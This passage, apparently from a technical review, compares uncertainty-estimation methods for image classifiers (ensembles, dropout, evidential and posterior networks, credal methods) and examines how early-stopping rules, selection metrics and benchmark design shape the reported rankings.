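All three columns come from the same training runs, so only the selection rule can explain the differences. On CIFAR-100, selecting by scaled loss lowers the test loss by about 0.03, and the 95% confidence intervals are well apart. If a paper used this rule for its own method and plain log loss for the baseline, it would report a gap of that size even if the two methods were identical. On SVHN the two rules are practically tied. On CIFAR-10 the gain is small and the intervals overlap, although a paired comparison of the runs might show a clear difference.

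On SVHN, selecting by accuracy was worse than selecting by log loss. The unscaled Brier score, which is less sensitive to overconfidence than log loss, matched the scaled loss on CIFAR-10 but was no better than log loss on CIFAR-100.

The team trained without weight decay to exaggerate the effect in their best-known plot, where the two minima are far apart. They also observed that regularisation strength and the step-size schedule change how calibration error develops, so the size of the gain will vary with the training recipe.

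The tabular experiments used two neural networks and XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, on 196 datasets. On most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, selecting by scaled loss gave a lower test loss than selecting by raw loss. Selecting by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show a clear advantage. In this setup, a dataset of 10,000 cases leaves 1,600 for validation. With fewer validation cases, even a single fitted temperature may be unreliable.

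These gains come from both stopping and configuration choice, because the team trained 30 random configurations for each dataset and split and used the same metric to choose the configuration and the epoch. A separate analysis used default settings to isolate the timing. On average, raw log loss reached its best value earliest, the Brier score later, and accuracy late. Temperature scaling moved the minimum of each loss to a later epoch.

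### Confidence level and expertise level

Berta and colleagues explain the two minima with a simple model. Let the features of diseased and healthy eyes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and let the classes be equally common. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives each eye the logit $z = w^\top x$. Define

$$s = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad a = \frac{2\,w^\top \mu}{s}$$

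The confidence level $s$ is the standard deviation of the logits within a class. The expertise level $a$ is the distance between the two classes' average logits, in units of $s$. Doubling the weights doubles $s$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the refinement error also depends only on $a$.

The logits of the two classes have means $as/2$ and $-as/2$. Comparing the two normal densities at $z$ gives true log-odds of disease of

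$$\frac{a}{s}\,z$$

The classifier outputs log-odds of $z$, so it is calibrated exactly when its confidence level equals its expertise level. If they differ, dividing the logits by a temperature of $s/a$ removes all the calibration error.

Suppose a network has $a = s = 2$ at an early epoch. It is calibrated and misclassifies 16% of eyes. Later, $a$ has risen to 2.4 and $s$ to 6. The error rate has fallen to 12%, but an eye with a logit of 3 gets a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.77. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 corrects this and keeps the lower error rate. Training on separable data keeps increasing $s$, as Soudry and colleagues showed, but $a$ cannot exceed its value at the best possible weights.

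The team also analysed logistic regression on such data, varying the penalty on large weights instead of the number of epochs. Calibration and refinement errors again reached their minima at different points. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the final log loss by 2% in one example with a best possible error rate of 10%, and by up to 25% in other settings. As the penalty weakened, calibration error reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, while refinement error did so first when a few informative features were mixed with many poor ones. Using raw validation loss can therefore lead an experimenter to stop too late as well as too early.

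### Rankings that reverse after averaging

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues showed in *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) that the better of two checkpoints can become the worse one after temperature scaling, ensembling or weight averaging. They average the weights of all checkpoints up to the chosen epoch.

The reversals were strongest with noisy labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the human labels were wrong, single ResNet-18 networks had their lowest test error around epoch 5, while an ensemble of weight-averaged networks had its lowest around epoch 60. Predictions on mislabelled training images switched class between epochs about twice as often as predictions on correctly labelled ones. Averaging can therefore cancel much of what the networks memorised from wrong labels while keeping the patterns they learned from correct ones.

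Choosing the checkpoint by its loss before the transformation can even make the transformation look harmful. On satellite images, single networks had a test loss of 1.583. Weight averaging and temperature scaling raised it to 1.627 when the team chose the epoch by the single network's validation loss, but lowered it to 1.554 when they chose the epoch by the loss after both steps. With the clean CIFAR-10 labels, the choice made no practical difference, with losses of 0.269 and 0.270.

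The epoch at which the plain network performs best may be too early for an ensemble built from the same runs. Experts often disagree on retinopathy grades, so these labels are probably closer to the noisy case than to the clean one.

### Stopping each method on its own loss

Training software usually reports the validation value of the loss it minimises, so the easiest rule is to stop each method on its own loss. But these losses are on different scales, and their minima mean different things. The effects described here are derived from the formulas, not from experiments that varied the stopping rule.

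For Bayesian weights, the monitored loss is the negative ELBO, which includes a KL penalty that does not depend on the validation images. In the earlier ImageNet example, this penalty would start near 70 per image without further scaling. A 1% fall in the penalty would lower the monitored loss by 0.7, enough to outweigh a rise of 0.5 in the log loss. Training could therefore continue long after the predictions had started to get worse.

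The evidential loss function changes during training because the weight $\lambda$ on its KL penalty grows. For the diseased eye in the earlier example, the same network has a loss of 0.10 when $\lambda = 0$ and 0.29 when $\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda$ rises over the first ten epochs, a patience rule may therefore restore a checkpoint from before the penalty had much effect. Computing the validation loss with the final $\lambda$ at every epoch avoids this.

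Because the posterior network's loss penalises having little evidence, it can keep falling while the predicted probabilities stay the same. Suppose 80% of a group of eyes are diseased and the network gives each of them $\alpha = (4, 1)$. The mean probability is 0.8, which is correct, and the average loss is 0.617. If further training raises the parameters to $(40, 10)$, the loss falls to 0.511, but the NLL of the predictive distribution stays at 0.500. An experimenter watching the training loss would therefore see progress even though NLL has not improved.

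Charpentier and colleagues used early stopping for all their networks, checking the loss every two epochs with a patience of 10. They do not say whether they checked each method's own loss or a common one. If they checked each method's own, they stopped their posterior, prior and dropout networks by different criteria.

### Dropout and other sampling methods

For methods that average several predictions, one must also choose whether to monitor the averaged prediction or the individual ones. Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* that the log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual predictions. If two passes assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, their average loss is 0.40, but the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36.

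An experimenter can validate a dropout network in three ways. With dropout off, the default in most software, the validation log loss measures the plain network's performance. That network is probably more confident than the average over many dropout passes, so its loss may start to rise earlier and trigger early stopping too soon. With a single dropout pass, the loss is noisy and, on average, too high. With several dropout passes averaged, the loss measures the predictions that the comparison will evaluate.

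The third option is the logical choice, but it multiplies the computation needed for validation. Ten passes every few epochs may be enough to choose a checkpoint, even if the final test uses 100. Testing how much the choice among the three options matters takes little computation. An experimenter could train one dropout network, select a checkpoint in each of the three ways and compare the test scores of the averaged predictions.

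Sampling methods also need a rule for when to stop drawing weights. Sommer and colleagues start from the trained members of an ensemble and draw further sets of weights from each one. They stop once the validation data provide strong evidence that the new draws improve on a reference network. For a vision transformer on a small subset of ImageNet, the ensemble had a log loss of 0.905 without sampling and 0.759 with 100 draws per member. When the reference was the first draw, the rule stopped after about ten draws, with a log loss of 0.795 and about three quarters of the gain. The rule tests only whether sampling helps at all, so it can stop while further draws would still improve the predictions.

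### Stopping ensemble members singly or together

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* compared stopping each ensemble member based on its own validation NLL with stopping all members when the NLL of their averaged prediction stopped improving. The experiments used image, graph, tabular and text data, with four or eight members and a patience of 10 epochs.

Stopping the members together led to longer training and gave the ensemble lower error and NLL on all four tasks. The individual members also became more accurate, but their NLL and calibration generally got worse. Averaging offsets some of the members' overconfidence, so the ensemble can benefit from extra epochs that would make a single network's probabilities worse. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further improvement.

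Building an ensemble from the plain network's best checkpoints puts the ensemble at a disadvantage. Joint stopping requires a validation set that no member trains on. The ensembles did worst when each member had a separate validation set, which rules out joint stopping.

### A common criterion or each method's own rule

The argument for using each method's own stopping rule is that a comparison should show what users will get, and users will probably follow the developers' instructions. But the gap between methods then reflects both the method and the stopping rule, just as the early comparisons with dropout networks trained for 40 epochs reflected both the method and its training time.

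The NLL of the predictive distribution is the most practical common criterion for early stopping, because every method outputs such a distribution and NLL puts them all on one scale. For dropout and ensembles, the experimenter can compute it after averaging the predictions. As with tuning, the experimenter should compute it after temperature scaling if users will recalibrate the networks. With only a few hundred validation cases, raw NLL is a reasonable fallback, since the advantage of the scaled version is unproven at that size.

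A shared stopping criterion based on NLL does not check the width of a Dirichlet distribution. The parameters $(4, 1)$ and $(40, 10)$ give the same NLL on every label, but their vacuities are 0.40 and 0.04. Two checkpoints with equal NLL can therefore differ greatly in epistemic uncertainty, especially if the evidence keeps growing as it did in the simulations by Jürgens and colleagues. For evidential and posterior networks, OOD AUROC is worth reporting at several checkpoints around the selected one, to show whether the result depends on the exact epoch.

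Comparing a common stopping criterion with each method's own rule needs no additional training. The experimenter can run every method to the same maximum number of epochs, save the checkpoints, and report the scores under both, along with the epoch each selects. If a method's best checkpoint is the last one, the method may still have been improving, and the experimenter should extend the run before ranking it.

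## What comparisons on a shared backbone have found

When uncertainty methods start from the same pretrained backbone, most are about as good as a plain softmax network at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found this on ImageNet in 2024, in the main controlled comparison until then. Later studies have similar results for this kind of error ranking, but their results on calibration and unfamiliar inputs partly conflict.

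### What each comparison held equal

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods on top of the same software model. On ImageNet, each network started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 weights and trained for 50 more epochs with the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. The plain network was 78.5% accurate. The ImageNet results cover eighteen methods because DUQ, which measures how far an image's features lie from a learned centre for each class, had memory and stability problems.

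The team tuned each method's learning rate and weight decay with ten trials of Bayesian optimisation. They took method-specific settings from the original papers or tuned them in the same search, then trained the best configuration with five seeds. The paper proposes no new method, and eight of the nineteen it compares come from an earlier benchmark by the same three researchers and a colleague.

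Giving each method the same number of trials is a strength, but ten trials are few for methods with several settings. The search also selected configurations by validation failure AUROC, which a configuration can raise by making more errors that are easy to detect. This may have exaggerated any tendency of a method to trade accuracy for a better failure AUROC.

Hofman and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark also fine-tunes a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for 20 epochs and with three seeds. It compares a plain network with 23 methods and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation performance. The settings generally come from the papers that introduced the methods, so the scores measure how each method performs with published defaults. Members of the team had developed some of the methods, including credal relative likelihood, which did well, and efficient credal prediction, which had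 the lowest ImageNet score for selective prediction.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) applied the 2024 design to MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. They trained thirteen methods on two small backbones pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-tiny. Two of the methods, including Baur's own masked attention, work only on the transformer. All networks were trained with the same optimiser and stopping rule, using five seeds.

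The chest X-ray study reused the best method-specific settings from Mucsányi and colleagues without tuning them further. Those settings had been chosen for photographs with one label each. An X-ray can show several findings at once, so the team had to adapt three of the methods, including the evidential head. None of the thirteen methods is an unmodified network. The closest is temperature scaling, which leaves the network's predicted classes unchanged.

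Bench and colleagues applied eight established techniques to pulse signals. Some of these recalibrate the output of others, so the eight are not all alternatives to one another. For detecting an irregular heartbeat, the team recalibrated dropout and the ensemble with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, but did not recalibrate the plain network. A recalibrated ensemble may therefore beat the plain network partly because of the recalibration. The study did not include an evidential or posterior network.

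### Detecting errors and making fewer of them

On ImageNet, most methods in the 2024 comparison had a failure AUROC within 0.014 of the plain network's. Newer methods did no better than the deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, except for the evidential and posterior networks, which separated their wrong predictions from their right ones considerably better.

The evidential and posterior networks were also less accurate. To account for accuracy, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is one minus the AURC. All methods except the Mahalanobis detector scored above 0.91, most were within 0.03 of each other, and only a few beat the plain network. The two networks performed worse on this metric than on failure AUROC. Their lead in failure AUROC also disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracies.

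The evidential network also had the best log score for predicting whether its own answer was correct, on clean images and at every level of distortion. The same reservation applies, because a less accurate classifier could get a good log score if its mistakes were easy to predict.

The methods have become hard to tell apart on this kind of task, which the paper describes as saturated, but their scores are still below the ideal. With an accuracy of 78.5%, a random ordering gives an area of 0.785 and an ideal one gives 0.975, so a score of 0.91 is about two thirds of the way from random to ideal. Ambiguous images and wrong labels may make some of the remaining third unattainable.

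Hofman and colleagues measured selective prediction with nearly the same area. The table gives their ImageNet results for ten of the methods. The last two columns give OOD AUROCs for images outside the 1,000 classes, first for objects that resemble ImageNet classes and then for textures or wild plants and animals. The credal wrapper uses the deep ensemble's trained networks but computes predictions and uncertainty differently.

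| Method | Selective prediction | OOD, similar objects | OOD, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Mean-field Bayesian weights | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
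| Subensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

In the 2026 paper, evidential and posterior networks were consistently worse than the plain network at selective prediction, whereas in the 2024 paper they were good at detecting errors. These findings are compatible because a lower error rate improves the score for selective prediction but not the score for error detection. In both papers, these networks scored low when the metric took accuracy into account.

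With temperature scaling, the score falls from 0.927 to 0.914, which is odd because dividing the logits by one number changes no predicted class. If both rows come from the same trained network, the whole drop comes from a change in how entropy ranks the images. With 1,000 classes, entropy depends on hundreds of very small probabilities, and a temperature changes their combined weight.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Hofman and colleagues kept the trained networks and replaced entropy with one minus the largest mean probability. The subensemble's score rose from 0.902 to 0.925 and Laplace's from 0.916 to 0.922, while the Bayesian network's fell from 0.930 to 0.920 and the deep ensemble's from 0.935 to 0.932. They call the measures nearly interchangeable for selective prediction. This holds for several methods, but the subensemble's gain of 0.023 is larger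 than the gaps between most methods in the table. The experiment did not include the plain network, whose score might also have changed.

On chest X-rays, most failure AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.75, and most accuracy–coverage areas were between 0.82 and 0.84. Baur and colleagues found that deep and shallow ensembles were among the best on both measures. A head trained to predict whether the classifier is right also had a high failure AUROC. DDU was clearly worse at detecting the classifier's errors, as was SWAG on the ResNet.

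### Calibration

On ImageNet, Laplace and temperature scaling ranked errors only as well as the plain network, but had a much lower ECE after fitting a quantity on validation data. Mucsányi and colleagues also measured ECE on mildly distorted images. On ImageNet, calibration held up well, and the evidential network and the shallow ensemble were even better calibrated than on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the plain network and the shallow ensemble became much worse calibrated. Calibration can improve under distortion even if a method does not recognise the distortion. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.75. If distortion lowers these to 0.55 and 0.60, the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05 because the network was already underconfident.

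On the chest X-rays, nearly every method had an ECE below 0.04, but the evidential network's was about 0.4 on both backbones. Baur and colleagues advise caution with evidential heads for this reason, but the reused settings are another possible cause. The earlier team had chosen the weight of the evidential penalty for tasks with ten and 1,000 classes, whereas each chest finding is a yes-or-no question. If the evidence stayed close to zero, the head would give every finding a probability near 0.5. For a finding present in a tenth of the images, that would be a gap of about 0.4, and recalibration could remove much of it.

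In the lung-nodule study described at the start, evidential training often gave one backbone the best calibration but reduced another to chance-level performance. Evidential heads seem unusually sensitive to the backbone and settings, so a single calibration score is weak evidence for or against them.

Baur and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. On the ResNet, SWAG had the lowest at 0.12, while almost all other methods were above 0.25. On the transformer, most methods were around 0.2. This measure is much noisier than ECE because a bin with only a few X-rays can determine it.

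For the pulse signals, Bench and colleagues also checked reliability within groups of predictions with similar uncertainty and within groups defined in other ways. This revealed problems that the overall metrics did not show. For example, intervals meant to contain 68% of blood pressures could contain 80% for younger patients and 56% for older ones, and overall coverage would still be 68% if the two groups were the same size. A clinic often has only one or a few measurements per patient, so it needs intervals that are right for that kind of patient.

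The blood-pressure techniques also produce different kinds of output, including normal distributions, quantiles and intervals. To compare them, the team converted the quantiles and intervals to the variance of a normal distribution. This puts every technique on one scale but discards any asymmetry in the original prediction, which could put techniques that do not assume a normal shape at a disadvantage.

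### Unfamiliar inputs

The deep ensemble and the credal wrapper provide the cleanest comparison in the 2026 benchmark because they use the same ten trained networks. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities and measures epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. The wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability the networks give each class and forms a credal set, which contains every distribution within those limits. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

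Suppose two members give an eye probabilities of disease of 0.3 and 0.6. The mutual information is 0.05. The credal set contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and the credal score is the difference between its highest entropy (0.69, at 0.5) and its lowest (0.61, at 0.3), which is 0.08. On ImageNet, replacing mutual information with the credal score raised the OOD AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 for similar objects and from 0.820 to 0.828 for very different images. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gains were 0.017 and 0.024. The training was the same for both scores, so better training does not explain the gains.

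Changing the formula can also sharply lower a method's score. When Hofman and colleagues measured disagreement by the class each member or sample predicted, the ensemble's OOD AUROC on iNaturalist images of plants and animals fell from 0.815 to 0.753. The AUROC of SNGP, the distance-aware method with a Gaussian-process head, fell from 0.781 to 0.506, which is about chance. This measure is zero whenever all members or samples agree on the most likely class, and they usually do.

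Much of the ensemble's advantage over the plain network on very different images may not require an ensemble. The plain network scored 0.779 and the ensemble 0.820, but temperature scaling reached 0.803 with a single network, and Laplace reached 0.821.

Results conflicted most clearly for ensembles that share a backbone. In 2024, the shallow ensemble was the best distribution-based method for detecting distorted ImageNet photographs, and it was one of the two best on the X-rays. The 2026 subensemble performed well below the plain network, with an OOD AUROC of 0.50 on CIFAR-10. This is probably because Hofman and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the linear heads. With fixed features, the cross-entropy of a linear head is convex, so heads with different starting weights move towards the same solution and end up agreeing. Mucsányi and colleagues trained the backbone together with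 its heads. They could also pick the best of several uncertainty scores, whereas Hofman and colleagues fixed the score in advance.

The evidential network's results also conflict. On the X-rays with a ResNet, its OOD AUROC was above 0.9, as were those of SWAG and the two ensembles. With the transformer, only the ensembles passed 0.9. In the 2026 benchmark, the evidential network was one of the worst methods. The two studies used very different unfamiliar inputs. Baur and colleagues altered ordinary X-rays with noise, blur and masks, strongly enough to lower the validation AUC by about 20%, while Hofman and colleagues used clean photographs of new objects. Hofman and colleagues' posterior network did even worse, at 0.547 and 0.564, but it was limited to 16 features for 1,000 classes and was not tuned, so the result is a poor guide to what the method can do.

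A classifier can also keep ranking its errors well on inputs that it often gets wrong. As Mucsányi and colleagues distorted ImageNet photographs more strongly, accuracy dropped below 25%, but failure AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-10, failure AUROC fell along with accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's variety of photographs makes the uncertainty more robust. Pretraining could also explain part of the difference, since only the ImageNet backbone was pretrained. Even if failure AUROC held steady, a clinic that refers a fixed share of cases would let through many more errors when accuracy falls this far.

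The 2024 paper also reports that training on all of CIFAR-10 instead of a tenth of it lowered the deep ensemble's average mutual information from 0.161 to 0.037, as should happen with an epistemic estimate. The ensemble's average expected entropy also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, although more training data cannot make the test images less ambiguous. The posterior network's average mutual information was only 0.008 even with a tenth of the data.

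### Ambiguous inputs and inputs worth labelling

Mucsányi and colleagues tested aleatoric estimates by comparing them with disagreement among people who had labelled the same ImageNet photographs. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. Baur and colleagues tested how well the estimates identified findings marked "uncertain" in the X-ray dataset. Almost all methods had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62, and the deep ensemble and DDU scored highest. None of the methods is good at this task, and the simpler ones do about as well as the ensembles.

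In the active-learning test on CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble had an average accuracy of 0.843 over all rounds, the highest in the 2026 benchmark. A plain network reached 0.815 when it chose images by margin, the gap between its two largest probabilities, and 0.794 when it chose them at random. An ensemble that chose images at random also reached 0.815, which is 0.021 above the plain network that did the same. So most of the deep ensemble's lead over the plain network that used margin came from being a better classifier, not from choosing better images.

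The evidential network averaged 0.622 on the same task, far below a plain network with random choice. On a table of handwritten-letter measurements with 26 classes, it averaged 0.177, while the plain network with random choice averaged 0.934. DUQ, SNGP and a network with input-dependent label noise also stayed below 0.30 there, while dropout reached 0.96. Scores this low suggest that the published settings did not suit the task. They show that using the defaults is risky, but not how these methods would rank after a search for better settings.

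### Whether rankings carry over to another dataset

Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their comparison on CIFAR-10 and, for each of thirteen metrics, correlated the new ranking of methods with the original one. The rank correlation was below 0.5 for nine metrics, and the best method changed for nine. The table shows six of the thirteen metrics.

| Metric | Rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
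|---|---|
| ECE | 0.61 |
| Accuracy–coverage area | 0.53 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.52 |
| OOD AUROC | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.22 |
| Agreement with human label disagreement | 0.08 |

The paper warns against treating CIFAR-10 results as an estimate of ImageNet performance. This is sound advice, but the networks differed along with the datasets. The CIFAR-10 networks were wide ResNets trained from scratch, while the ImageNet networks were pretrained ResNet-50s. The difference in backbone or pretraining could also have changed how the methods ranked.

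Near-ties also lower a rank correlation. On CIFAR-10, most failure AUROCs were within 0.02 of the plain network's, and nearly every accuracy–coverage area was above 0.99. When scores are this close, small random differences can reorder many methods. The low correlation for human disagreement may be partly due to the labels, which were collected by slightly different procedures for the two datasets.

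Bayesian weights show a similar reversal in the 2026 benchmark. Their selective-prediction score was slightly higher than the plain network's on ImageNet (0.930 against 0.927) but lower on CIFAR-10 (0.982 against 0.993). The prior may be responsible, because the team centred it on pretrained weights for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10.

### The results side by side

The table lists the best methods in each comparison. It includes the CIFAR-10 results of Paplhám and colleagues, described earlier. It omits the comparison by Bench and colleagues because they name no overall winner.

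| Comparison | Backbone | Choice of settings | Best methods by metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues, ImageNet | pretrained ResNet-50 | ten trials per method, by failure AUROC | failure AUROC: evidential and posterior networks; ECE: Laplace and temperature scaling among the best; OOD AUROC (mild distortion): Mahalanobis detector |
| Mucsányi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet | ten trials per method, by failure AUROC | abstention adjusted for accuracy: deep ensemble; OOD AUROC (mild distortion): Mahalanobis detector |
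| Baur and colleagues, chest X-rays | pretrained ResNet-18 and ViT-tiny | reused from the 2024 comparison | failure AUROC and accuracy–coverage area: ensembles among the best; OOD AUROC: ensembles on ViT-tiny, with SWAG and the evidential network close on ResNet-18; maximum calibration error: SWAG on ResNet-18 |
| Hofman and colleagues, ImageNet | pretrained ResNet-50 | mostly original papers | selective prediction: deep ensemble; OOD AUROC: credal relative likelihood (similar objects), credal wrapper (very different images) |
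| Hofman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | mostly original papers | selective prediction: deep ensemble, tied with two credal methods built from ensembles; OOD AUROC: credal wrapper; active learning: deep ensemble |
| Paplhám and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | mostly an existing library | selective prediction (log loss, adjusted for overall error): evidential network; OOD AUROC (similar images) and active learning: deep ensemble |

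Deep ensembles, or methods built from them, are at or near the top in most rows. But the last two rows are probably not separate evidence. Paplhám is an author of both papers, and both report the same OOD AUROCs on similar images for Laplace (0.87) and NatPN (0.26), so both seem to use the same trained networks.

The ensemble also achieved its lead with more compute, which none of these comparisons equalised. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues needed about 25 hours to train an ensemble-based model and 3 hours to train a single one. Averaged over all coverages, the ensemble lowered the error rate among accepted images from 7.3% to 6.5%. A plain network given eight times the training, or a larger backbone using the same total compute, might have closed that gap, but a comparison restricted to one backbone cannot test whether a larger one would.

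The two rows where evidential or posterior networks do best both use metrics that depend little or not at all on how many errors a method makes. In the rows where accuracy affects the score, neither type of network is among the winners. Monte Carlo dropout does not lead any row. On ImageNet, its scores in the 2026 benchmark were within 0.006 of the plain network's on all three tasks, even though it used 100 passes per image instead of one.
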